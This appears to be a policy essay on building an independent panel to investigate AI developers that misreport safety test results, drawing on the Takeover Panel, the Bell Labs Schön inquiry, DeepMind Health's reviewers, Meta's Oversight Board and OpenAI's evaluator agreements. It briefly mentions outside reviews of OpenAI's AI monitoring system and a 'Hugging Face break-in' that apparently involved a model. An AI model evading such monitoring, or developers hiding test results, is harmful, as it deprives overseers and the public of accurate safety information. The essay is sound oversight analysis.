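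*Who Can Say No?* proposes a body of five to seven members serving three-year terms. Only a majority of the other members could remove one. The body would publish a register of which developers had answered its questions and an annual account of its own funding, decisions and mistakes. If no developer or fund had taken part after two years, it would dissolve and say so. These are good protections for a panel's independence, though the body would not see internal records.

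Charnock and colleagues go furthest on access and on what happens after a finding. Their evaluators would report to a named senior employee responsible for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that failed, the evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body, although Charnock and colleagues expect this step to come as the practice matures. Going to the board works when managers have kept bad news from it, but is less useful when the board approved the misleading statement.

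| | Cattell and colleagues | *Who Can Say No?* | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a case | The developer rejects someone's flaw report | A regular deadline for developers' answers | The evaluators find a problem |
| Evidence | The reporter's examples and data requested from the developer | The developer's published answers | Internal systems, staff and documents |
| Result | The panel recognises the flaw or does not | A public judgement with reasons and the developer's reply | A detailed public report at least every quarter |
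| If the developer resists | The panel can overrule its rejection | The body publishes the failure to answer | The concern goes to the board, and eventually to government |

Only the first design begins with a complaint from an outsider, and only the third gives investigators enough access to find a hidden test run. A panel on misreporting could take the appeal process from the first, the published reply and secure terms of office from the second, and the access and escalation rules from the third. Developers would have to agree to more under this combination than under any one of the three designs.

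### What OpenAI has accepted so far

OpenAI's recent agreements with evaluators are the best evidence of what terms a developer will accept. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test a monitoring system. This was apparently separate from their inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that "never left the premises". OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information.

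The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. This is the worst of the terms for a panel, because a reader of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed a password or a conclusion. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI also told them it had fixed the problems affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The November agreements handle redaction better. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is close to the clause a panel would need.

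The terms covering interviews with staff are much weaker. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. If an engineer told a panel working under this rule that a higher test score had been left out of a system card, the panel could publish the allegation only if OpenAI or the logs confirmed it. The rule protects the company from gossip, and a panel with full access to the logs could work under it. If the panel didn't have the logs, the developer could keep the engineer's account out of the report by declining to confirm it.

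OpenAI also controls much of what the assessors see. Mother Jones reports that it can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Goodfire has the vaguest terms, which give it "deep access" to models and systems. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings.

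Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects the work to deepen, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

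The critics are right that this is not an employee's access. A request for an interview may be refused, and an employee with a complaint about the company may not want the company to know. Lack of access to messages would matter even more to a panel on misreporting, which would need them to learn what the people who wrote a system card knew. OpenAI is also reasonably concerned that work chats contain personal information and unrelated business secrets. But the panel wouldn't need all of them. A neutral searcher could look through only the messages of the few people who worked on the disputed test, from its first run to the release.

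Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced OpenAI to make these agreements. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the American government and several AI companies, and didn't mention its chief executive's pledge. Some of these limits may suit the assessors' work, which is to study models and safeguards. But the limits suggest that a developer will accept close inspection and unfavourable findings more readily than unsupervised conversations with its staff.

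### How the Takeover Panel made itself obeyed

Britain's Takeover Panel had great power for almost forty years without statutory authority. Financial institutions in the City of London founded it in 1968, with the Bank of England's encouragement, to apply a code of conduct for company takeovers. It could not fine anyone or compel witnesses to appear, but it could reprimand an offender in private, censure it in public, or report it to another body. The Stock Exchange could suspend trading in a company's shares, and professional associations could discipline their members. Banks and brokers that wanted work on future takeovers also had good reason to refuse a client that defied the Panel, a practice known as cold-shouldering.

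These indirect powers could cost companies a lot of money. In 1989 the Panel ruled that Guinness had broken the code when it bought the drinks company Distillers in 1986, and Guinness had to pay former Distillers shareholders about £85 million. The Panel's full-time staff, many on loan from City firms, also worked quickly, giving rulings while a bid was still under way. A company that disagreed could go to the full Panel and, in some cases, to a separate appeal committee. The Panel gained a statutory basis only in 2006, when Britain implemented a European directive on takeovers.

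*Who Can Say No?* gives an older example from New York. Before the United States had a central bank, the city's clearing house, where banks settled payments with one another, examined its members when rumours spread about them. It published the results and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination.

In both cases the offender stood to lose something it needed from other people. An AI developer that ignored a critical report would lose nothing automatically. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that investment funds, insurers, cloud providers and customers could make outside supervision a condition of doing business. Cloud providers are the least promising, because some have invested in developers or build competing models. Large customers might do more. A hospital group or a government department could require its AI supplier to belong to the panel's scheme and to correct any statement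 the panel finds misleading. Until enough customers did so, the panel could censure developers but would lack the Takeover Panel's means of making censure damaging.

### When can a court review the panel?

The English Court of Appeal considered the Takeover Panel's odd position in December 1986, in a case reported the following year as *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin*. Datafin was competing with Norton Opax to buy McCorquodale, a printing company. Datafin complained that Norton Opax had broken the code's rules on investors acting together, and when the Panel dismissed the complaint, Datafin asked the courts to intervene. The Panel argued that judges could review only bodies that drew their power from statute or the royal prerogative.

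The court disagreed. Sir John Donaldson, the presiding judge, observed that the Panel operated "without visible means of legal support" but had considerable power. The government had chosen to rely on it, other bodies' legal powers reinforced its rulings, and companies could not realistically opt out. The judges held that a court could consider the nature of a body's power as well as its source, so a body that performs a public function may be open to judicial review even if no statute created it.

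Datafin lost anyway, because the judges found nothing wrong with the Panel's decision. They said courts should usually let the Panel's rulings stand while a bid was in progress and correct any mistakes afterwards, for the benefit of later cases. They would also give the Panel considerable freedom to interpret its own code. This approach kept companies from using lawsuits to delay each other's bids.

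An AI panel founded only on contracts would probably not be subject to judicial review in England at first. The judges in *Datafin* distinguished the Takeover Panel from private arbitrators, whose authority comes from the parties' agreement. In a later case the Court of Appeal refused to review a decision by the Jockey Club, which then regulated British horse racing, partly because the owner of a disqualified horse had agreed to its rules. A developer could still sue an AI panel for breaking its contract, for example by refusing to hear a reply. If governments began to rely on the panel's findings when buying or licensing models, the argument for judicial review would grow stronger. Courts elsewhere may decide differently, so the agreement should state which country's law applies.

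A panel that has kept its promises has little to fear from this kind of review. A judge will usually ask whether the panel gave notice, heard both sides and came to a conclusion that a reasonable body could reach. A judge would rarely overturn a finding just because the panel got a difficult question about elicitation wrong.

### Defamation and indemnity

A statement that a company misled the public about the safety of its product could damage its reputation, and the company or its staff may sue. Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, three professors who check published research on their blog, Data Colada, faced a lawsuit over their findings. In June 2023 they published evidence that someone had tampered with data in four papers co-written by Francesca Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School. Gino, who denies wrongdoing, sued them and Harvard that August for at least $25 million.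 Supporters raised more than $300,000 online for the researchers' defence.

In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed the defamation claims. He treated the researchers' conclusions largely as opinions based on evidence they had shown their readers, and American law protects such opinions. He allowed Gino's claim that Harvard had broken its contract with her to continue. By then the researchers had spent more than a year as defendants in a suit that could have ruined them.

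A panel would have a weaker version of the Data Colada researchers' defence. The researchers could publish their spreadsheets and calculations, so anyone could check their reasoning. If a panel writes "confidential logs show that the developer omitted a higher score", readers have to take those facts on trust, and a court is less likely to treat the statement as opinion. Every redaction therefore adds to the legal risk. The agreement could bar a developer from suing over a statement if the developer itself insisted on keeping the supporting evidence secret.

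Developers would promise not to sue the panel, its members or the complainant over anything said in good faith during a case. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar "safe harbour" for evaluators, covering the tests they run within the agreed scope and the findings they report. Such a promise binds only those who sign it, so an engineer whom readers could recognise from the report, or a rival company mentioned in passing, could still sue. The panel can reduce this risk by describing what the company did, avoiding names, and making findings about someone's state of mind only when the evidence is strong.

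Where the panel is based also affects how well it is protected from lawsuits over its reports. The term sheet in *Who Can Say No?* suggests a country with strong protection for published judgement, and lists Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands as candidates. In England, a for-profit company suing over a statement must show that it caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss, and there is a defence for responsible publication in the public interest. California lets defendants ask a court to dismiss weak claims about public issues early and recover their legal fees. But a report published online can be read anywhere, so claimants may have some choice of where to sue.

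The panel's members therefore need an indemnity, a promise that someone else will pay their legal costs and any damages. This is essential if they are unpaid, since few experts would risk their savings for volunteer work. The indemnity should pay lawyers' bills as they arrive, because members may run out of money while waiting for reimbursement. It should also cover the staff and any outside testers, continue after a member leaves, and exclude only dishonest conduct. To back the indemnity, the panel would need insurance or a reserve fund in place before it heard its first case. If developers pay into that fund, the agreement should forbid them to reclaim or withhold the money while a case is open.

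## Can unpaid experts carry out such investigations?

Unpaid experts could probably investigate a narrow complaint about a safety test if paid staff did most of the work and the developer gave them access to its records. No outside body appears to have shown that unpaid members can do this alone. The most useful precedents come from a physics laboratory, a health-technology company and a social network. They suggest that pay mainly affects how much time members can give, and that the sponsor's attitude largely determines what evidence they see.

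### Four months at Bell Labs

In 2002 a committee of five scientists and engineers investigated Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent. Schön had reported striking results, including a plastic that lost all electrical resistance when cooled, but other laboratories could not reproduce them. That spring, physicists noticed that graphs in different papers, supposedly showing different materials, matched even in their random noise.

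Bell Labs asked Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University to lead the inquiry. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that Beasley helped choose the other members. One worked at Bell Labs and another at a company that Lucent had spun off. Beasley argued that such members could explain the institution to the others and give the inquiry legitimacy among Bell Labs researchers. The committee used the American government's policy on research misconduct as a guide, although the policy did not formally apply to work without federal money.

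It is unclear whether the members were paid, so the case can't prove that volunteers can do this work. Bell Labs did not mention a fee in its executive summary of the findings, and the Associated Press wrote only that the company had "retained" the five, according to CRN's *Bell Labs Fires Superconductivity Researcher*. But the members had careers elsewhere, as those of an AI panel would, and they finished in about four months.

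The committee first had to settle what the allegations were. Suspicion had begun with six papers, but by 20 June, when the committee closed its list, people had challenged 25 papers with 20 co-authors. Bell Labs' *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes how the committee picked 24 allegations to examine, sent questionnaires to all the co-authors, and interviewed Schön and the three who had worked with him most. The committee could not check the original measurements, since Schön had deleted almost all his raw data, reportedly for lack of space on his old computer, and none of his devices still worked. However, the electronic drafts of many papers still contained the processed numbers behind the graphs.

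Those numbers were enough for the committee to expose Schön. In the paper on the superconducting plastic, two curves were supposed to show measurements at different concentrations of electric charge. When the committee divided one curve by 3.96, it matched the other at every point but one. In another paper, he had replaced part of a curve with the output of a mathematical formula. "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better," he told the committee, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002).

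The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases. It called six others troubling but not proven, and found that the other two had no clear connection to a publication. It cleared the co-authors of misconduct but felt unable to decide whether one of them should have done more to check the results, because physicists had no agreed standard for what co-authors owe their readers. It also declined to say whether any of the claimed effects were real. Bell Labs published the 127-page report the day after receiving it and immediately fired Schön. The company then withdrew six American patent applications and tightened its record-keeping rules.

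The committee had no raw measurements and repeated no experiments, yet it proved that Schön had manipulated data. This should encourage anyone planning a panel on AI tests. But the committee needed Bell Labs' help to do so. In *May 28, 2002*, a blog post written ten years later, a committee member recalls waiting several weeks for internal records, partly because the members had to be sure that Lucent would indemnify them. The company then gave them a large binder from its own earlier inquiries, along with managers' emails about Schön. The members had no easy way to check that the emails were complete.

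Bell Labs had good reason to cooperate, since the accused was an employee it could dismiss. In most misreporting cases, the accused would be the company that held the records. According to *May 28, 2002* (2012), the binder showed that managers had been seriously concerned about Schön's work since at least the summer of 2001, although some of them kept praising it in public. Bell Labs had asked the committee to examine Schön's papers, but not its managers' public statements. A panel on system cards would have to question a company about its own public statements, and could expect less cooperation.

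### DeepMind Health's unpaid reviewers

The best-documented unpaid panel oversaw the health division of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014. When DeepMind launched the division in February 2016, Mustafa Suleyman, one of the company's founders, chose nine outside reviewers to scrutinise it. They included a hospital doctor, a medical editor and a former member of Parliament, Julian Huppert, who became the chair. The division's first product was Streams, an app that alerted doctors at the Royal Free hospital in London to signs of kidney injury. Critics objected that the hospital had given a Google company access to patients' records.

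The reviewers had unusual freedom. They signed no confidentiality agreement, chose their own subjects, and could see any information except confidential patient data. Their only fixed duty was to publish an annual report, and DeepMind had no say in what they wrote. They had their own secretariat and a nominal budget of £50,000 a year from DeepMind, and spent £59,315 in the first year.

The panel hired specialists to do much of the technical work. The reviewers commissioned a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the locks on the data centre, then published its findings in full, including a few minor flaws. They also paid independent lawyers, who concluded that DeepMind had not taken more control of the hospital's data than the law allowed. Britain's Information Commissioner finished her own investigation in July 2017. She found that the hospital had broken data protection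 law, and agreed with the lawyers that DeepMind had only been processing data on the hospital's behalf. The nine part-time reviewers could not have reached those conclusions on their own authority, but they knew which questions to ask and could pay specialists to answer them.

The reviewers were less successful at reconstructing what the company had intended. When a journalist asked how DeepMind's plans for the Royal Free had changed over time, reviewer Eileen Burbidge replied that the panel had not discussed this with the company (Quartz, *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data*). A panel on misreporting would need to answer that kind of question in nearly every case. This gap may reflect the reviewers' remit more than their effort, since nobody had asked them to rule on an accusation.

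The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) said in its first report that members worked without pay "as a marker of independence", but it judged the arrangement "not sustainable". The work was heavy and complicated, and it left some reviewers out of pocket. Those whose employers would not donate their time struggled to work as much as the panel needed. One-year terms were also too short for members to master the subject.

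The reviewers considered four options. DeepMind could pay each member a fee, a foundation could pay the fee, DeepMind could give money to a charity for each member's work, or the panel could continue unpaid. They thought people might ask why a foundation should save DeepMind money, and that donations to charity would still limit membership to those who could afford to work for nothing. They preferred a fee from DeepMind, which members could keep or give away. DeepMind agreed to pay each member £6,157 a year, the amount a non-executive director in the National Health Service received. For nine members that comes to about £55,000, more than the panel's nominal budget.

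The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) recorded other new terms in its second report. Members would have to attend at least three of the four meetings each year. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say over new appointments, and the company would get five working days' notice of anything members published outside the annual report. Nothing shows that DeepMind demanded these terms in exchange for the money. Still, a company's control over appointments threatens a panel's independence more than a fee of this size does, and DeepMind had that control when members were unpaid.

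The panel ended after about two and a half years, when Google reorganised its health work. Google gave this change of direction as the reason, but according to Techzine's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the reviewers and DeepMind had also disagreed about access to information, whether recommendations were binding, and how independent DeepMind could remain from Google. Huppert, in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, attributes the end to the reorganisation but describes a related problem. Because the reviewers had no duty of confidentiality, DeepMind couldn't tell them about some plans at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Paying the reviewers would not have solved this, but a panel that had agreed to keep the evidence confidential would be less likely to face the same problem.

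Huppert calls the results "a mixed bag". He believes the panel improved how DeepMind Health worked, for example in how it consulted patients, but failed to show the public that the company deserved trust. In his view, journalists were so used to sanitised reports that they took the panel's published criticisms as hints of something worse. An AI panel might meet the same reaction when it publishes its first adverse finding. Neither team that inherited DeepMind Health's work appointed a similar panel.

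### Advice without an investigation

Google's other outside panel collapsed before it could do any work. On 26 March 2019 the company announced an eight-member council to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew, and critics objected to the appointment of a drone company's chief executive. Google dissolved the council on 4 April. The council failed because Google had picked its members without building support for them among its staff or the public, and had given it no powers that might have made it worth defending, not because of pay.

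The UK Research Integrity Office has lasted much longer because it promises to do less. It is a charity, founded in 2006 and funded largely by subscriptions from universities and other research organisations. A small paid staff runs it with help from volunteer expert advisers. Anyone worried about a piece of research can ask it for confidential advice. It also publishes a model procedure for investigating misconduct and can help a university find outside experts to sit on an investigation panel. But it is not a regulator, and it cannot demand documents or make anyone follow its advice. The university that employs the accused researcher conducts the investigation and decides the outcome.

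This division of labour suits volunteers, because an adviser can answer a question in an afternoon without establishing who did what. It works tolerably well because universities have other reasons to investigate. Public funders expect them to have a proper procedure, and a university that ignored an obvious fraud could put its grants at risk. Even so, in 2018 a parliamentary committee recommended a new national body to check that universities were handling allegations properly. A developer that received similar advice about a complaint could simply ignore it.

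An advisory office could still be a useful part of an AI panel. A former employee who suspects that a developer left out a test result may not know whether the omission counts as misreporting, or which records would prove it. A volunteer with experience of running evaluations could help her write a specific complaint, or tell her that she has misunderstood the test. That adviser should take no part in judging the case.

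### A paid board that the company misled

Unlike volunteers, the members of Meta's Oversight Board receive substantial pay for their part-time work, and full-time staff research their cases. The Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, then called Facebook, initially put $130 million into a trust to fund the Board, so that managers could not cut off its money after an unwelcome decision. Meta is still the trust's only contributor, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), an essay by one of the Board's founding members. The essay also reports that the Board now recruits its own members, and that its rulings on individual cases bind Meta but its wider recommendations don't.

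In 2021 the Board had to decide whether Facebook had been right to suspend Donald Trump. It asked the company 46 questions, of which Facebook refused to answer seven and only partly answered two. When Facebook referred the case, it also failed to mention cross-check, its special system for reviewing posts by prominent users. It disclosed the system only after the Board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process, and then said that cross-check affected a "small number" of decisions. That September, the Wall Street Journal published leaked documents showing that the system covered millions of users.

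The Board complained publicly in October that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming". The company admitted that its description could have been misleading, and agreed to give the Board internal documents for a review of cross-check. The Board published that review in December 2022. Despite its money and staff, the Board learned the scale of the system only through a leak. But its members were willing to accuse Facebook of misleading them, even though their fees ultimately came from the company. It probably helped that the money was already in a trust and that the Board had its own public reputation to protect.

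A panel on AI testing could easily be in the same position. A developer could answer every question truthfully and still leave out the one test run that mattered, because the panel didn't know to ask about it. To guard against this, the panel could require the developer to disclose anything relevant to the complaint, even if no one asked for it. It would still need to check the answers against the developer's computing records.

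### Grading developers from outside

Some expert panels already judge AI developers without access. For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collects what companies have published and sends them a questionnaire. Outside specialists then grade each company in several areas, such as its safety framework and its plans for controlling more capable systems.

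Frontier Watch, a project of the public benefit corporation Q16, assesses AI capability in general. It has been recruiting volunteers to estimate each quarter, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far AI has progressed towards superintelligence. Panellists may not work for the developers they assess, and the organisers expect them to spend a few hours per quarter on the task. The first full round was due in October 2026. Q16 also sells a more detailed analysis, so the volunteers are contributing to a commercial product.

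Volunteers can grade developers for an index because the organisers bring them the evidence and nobody has to prove anything against a particular company. Their disagreements are also easier to handle than those of an investigative panel. If one reviewer gives a developer a B and another a D, the index can report a C. But a panel can't average its members' views when four think a developer hid a test run and three think the run never happened. The members need to find the log or explain why they can't.

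A grade can also reward a company for hiding results that an investigation should uncover. Suppose two developers run the same test and both get an alarming result. One publishes it, and the other leaves it out of its system card. Reviewers who see only published material may give the second company the higher grade, since its model appears safer and nothing in the report looks wrong. A questionnaire helps only if the company answers honestly. Ratings are more useful for finding where companies disclose little, which could help a panel or a whistleblower decide where to look.

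### What 336 hours would cover

If seven unpaid members each give four hours a week for twelve weeks, they supply 336 hours in total, about eight working weeks for one full-time person. The table shows how quickly an investigation could use up those hours. The figures for each task are rough assumptions, but not inflated ones.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly meetings | Seven members for one hour, twelve times | 84 |
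| Reading a 240-page system card | Seven members at 30 pages an hour | 56 |
| Nine interviews | Two members for four hours each, including preparation and notes | 72 |
| Writing the report and dealing with replies | Two members for 30 hours each | 60 |
| Examining the test records | Whatever is left | 64 |

The last line is the problem, because complaints about autonomous hacking or AI research would often involve far more text than the members could read in 64 hours. A long test of hacking ability can produce a log of a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 50 hours to read it. The members would have time for one complete log and part of another, but the disputed score might depend on a hundred. They could skip a great deal of repetitive computer output. Some complaints would also involve much shorter records. If the test consisted of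 200 biology questions with answers of a few paragraphs, 64 hours would probably be enough to read them all.

The sum also overstates what volunteers can do, because it treats all hours as equal. Someone who works on a case two evenings a week has to recall each time where the analysis stood. Interviews and visits to a developer's secure computers have to happen during office hours. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI, which is only about 144 hours between them at eight hours a day. But they could concentrate on one problem, and they left most of the reading to AI agents.

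Nobody seems to have published the hours that Beasley's committee worked. If its five members had given only four hours a week over 17 weeks, they would have worked 340 hours in total, or about 14 for each allegation, including interviews and writing. Given how closely they examined the data, they probably worked considerably more.

### Paid staff and unpaid members

The obvious solution is to have a few paid investigators prepare the case and unpaid members decide it. Three full-time staff would add 1,440 hours over twelve weeks, more than four times the hours the seven members could give. They could secure the records, match logs to computing bills, arrange reruns with a third-party evaluator and draft a chronology. They would still need AI tools to read 5,000 hours' worth of logs.

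Members could then spend their time on the decisions that need their judgement and reputation, such as what the disputed sentence meant, which tests to repeat, what to ask the most important witnesses and whether an omission misled readers. They should also read the raw evidence behind any adverse finding and check some logs picked at random. Otherwise the staff would in effect decide the case, because members who saw only a summary would not know what it had left out. The staff would also need protection from the developer's influence, since their independence would matter at least as much as the members'.

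A smaller group would waste less time on meetings and duplicate reading. Three members giving ten hours a week, instead of seven giving four, would have 360 hours in total. Weekly meetings would take 36 hours instead of 84, and reading the system card would take 24 instead of 56. If the other tasks took the same time, 168 hours would be left for the test records, more than two and a half times as many as the larger group would have. The other panel members could remain available for appeals or the next complaint.

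But ten hours a week is more than a full working day, and few people can work that much unpaid. Lack of pay would hurt the panel most by limiting who could join. It would favour professors whose universities encourage public service, retired people and those with private means. Younger engineers who have recently run the same kind of test might be the best at spotting a suspicious log, but they would find it harder to take part. Unpaid members also have less reason to stay when a dispute drags on for months or a developer's lawyers become unpleasant.

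Pay explains much less about what these bodies could find out. Bell Labs supplied its internal files because it wanted to know whether one of its scientists had committed fraud. DeepMind gave its unpaid reviewers access, but could not show them everything at Alphabet. Facebook withheld important facts from a Board whose members were well paid. These bodies had such different tasks that comparing them can't isolate the effect of pay, but higher pay seems unlikely to have produced the missing information at DeepMind or Facebook.

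A panel could therefore keep a pool of unpaid members for general meetings and advice, and pay a fixed daily rate to the three who take on a case. The rate should be the same whatever they conclude, and members who prefer to work unpaid could give the money away, as DeepMind's reviewers proposed.

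## Who can sit on a panel without a conflict of interest?

Almost nobody who can judge a dispute over a frontier AI test is free of ties to the industry. People usually learn to run such tests at a developer, or at an evaluator that depends on developers for access to their models. A panel that excluded all of them would struggle to understand the logs. It can instead bar people from voting on any case where they stand to gain or lose by the outcome, and still hear them as witnesses.

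### What refusing a fee leaves in place

Suppose the panel is hearing the complaint about the missing five-attempt score, and an engineer offers to serve without the usual $20,000 fee. She left the developer 18 months ago and still owns $2 million of its shares. If a finding against the developer lowered its share price by 1 per cent, she would lose $20,000, the same amount as the fee. The shares are a worse problem than the fee because their value depends partly on her vote, while the fee would be the same whatever she decided. She may not be able to sell the shares, since people from AI companies usually have to wait before they can cash out their equity, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*.

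Koivula and Tlaie also warn about assessors who rely on repeat contracts from one company, or who later take a job at a company they have assessed. A panel member who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason to judge it leniently, even if she is unpaid now.

Dependence on access is harder to avoid. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, as Tom's Guide reported. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks, prompted by fear of leaks to rivals, about barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would remove the conflict of working for two rivals at once, but it would make each evaluator depend more heavily on a single company.

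A developer might also buy its evaluator. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, one of its four assessors, and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a later offer is still possible.

Ties through donors are the least direct. Some wealthy people have invested in AI developers and also fund AI safety research. A researcher living on such a grant depends on someone who owns shares in a developer, even though she owns none herself. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That rule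 is strong, but it doesn't cover investors who hold no post at a company.

Ties can also make a member too harsh. Mowshowitz quotes three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. They probably understand OpenAI's records better than almost anyone outside the company, but OpenAI could fairly object to any of them judging a complaint against it.

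The UN's climate-science panel, the IPCC (2024), counts a tie as a conflict of interest only if the person could make a "direct and material gain" from what the panel publishes. It does not count strong opinions as conflicts, but it tries to balance them when it selects people. It also ignores interests that have expired and can't reasonably affect what someone does now. Under these rules, the engineer could not serve while she owned the shares, but a former colleague who had sold his could. The researcher with the grant could probably serve, since any gain to her would be indirect.

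That may be too lenient for a panel whose only power is its credibility. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Someone lacks the latter if a reasonable outsider who knew all the facts, including the safeguards, would conclude that their judgement was compromised. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* says that allegations of a conflict can undermine a panel's report "however competent a panel may be".

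### The UN panel and the developers' funders

In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This could mean that the UN knew about the ties and believed it was managing them or, much more embarrassingly, that it had overlooked them.

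UN documents confirm the background but apparently not the allegation. The UN says that the General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, and the UN's list of members includes some from the private sector. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* reported that the nominees included Joelle Barral, who leads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a researcher at a Microsoft laboratory. A job at an AI company is a closer tie than a grant from one of its investors, and these jobs were public from the start.

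When the UN announced the nominees, Secretary-General António Guterres said that all of them would serve in a personal capacity, independently of any government, company or institution. A member therefore does not speak for her employer, but the same organizations still pay her salary and fund her laboratory.

The resolution that created the UN's AI panel did not specify how the panel would settle its procedures, because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, according to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At the IPCC, by contrast, all member states together decide the rules on conflicts of interest. When the General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific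 Panel*.

Two months before Ahmed's article, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) warned about the panel's lack of disclosure. The panel had named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and his co-authors, one of whom had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, said explicitly that this was not evidence of capture. Members may have declared their interests to the UN in private. But if the UN had still published nothing by September, it could not point to any record showing that it had already considered the ties Ahmed described.

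A tie to a donor doesn't show that any member softened a judgement about OpenAI or Anthropic. But critics have complained that the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in blamed the model more than the company, and readers who know about the donors could suspect that those ties influenced it. A panel on misreporting would be more exposed to this suspicion because three people might decide whether one company misled the public, whereas the UN panel has 40 members and summarises a whole field.

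### Why Anthropic chose Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Accenture, a large consulting company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the testing of Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. They also planned joint products for banks, healthcare and government. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore cost Accenture business, and its consultants would have to explain the report to clients they had just advised to use Claude. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few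 days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture would therefore be an awkward judge of either developer, and it also has a general interest in its clients' confidence in AI.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter set three minimum conditions. The developers of the most capable models should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition, but there is no sign that it fails the other two.

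Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that Accenture understands how businesses use AI and will bring that perspective to the tests. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent and there was no settled system for funding it, but that the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. It was also discussing pilots that METR and other nonprofits would fund themselves. The agreement is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

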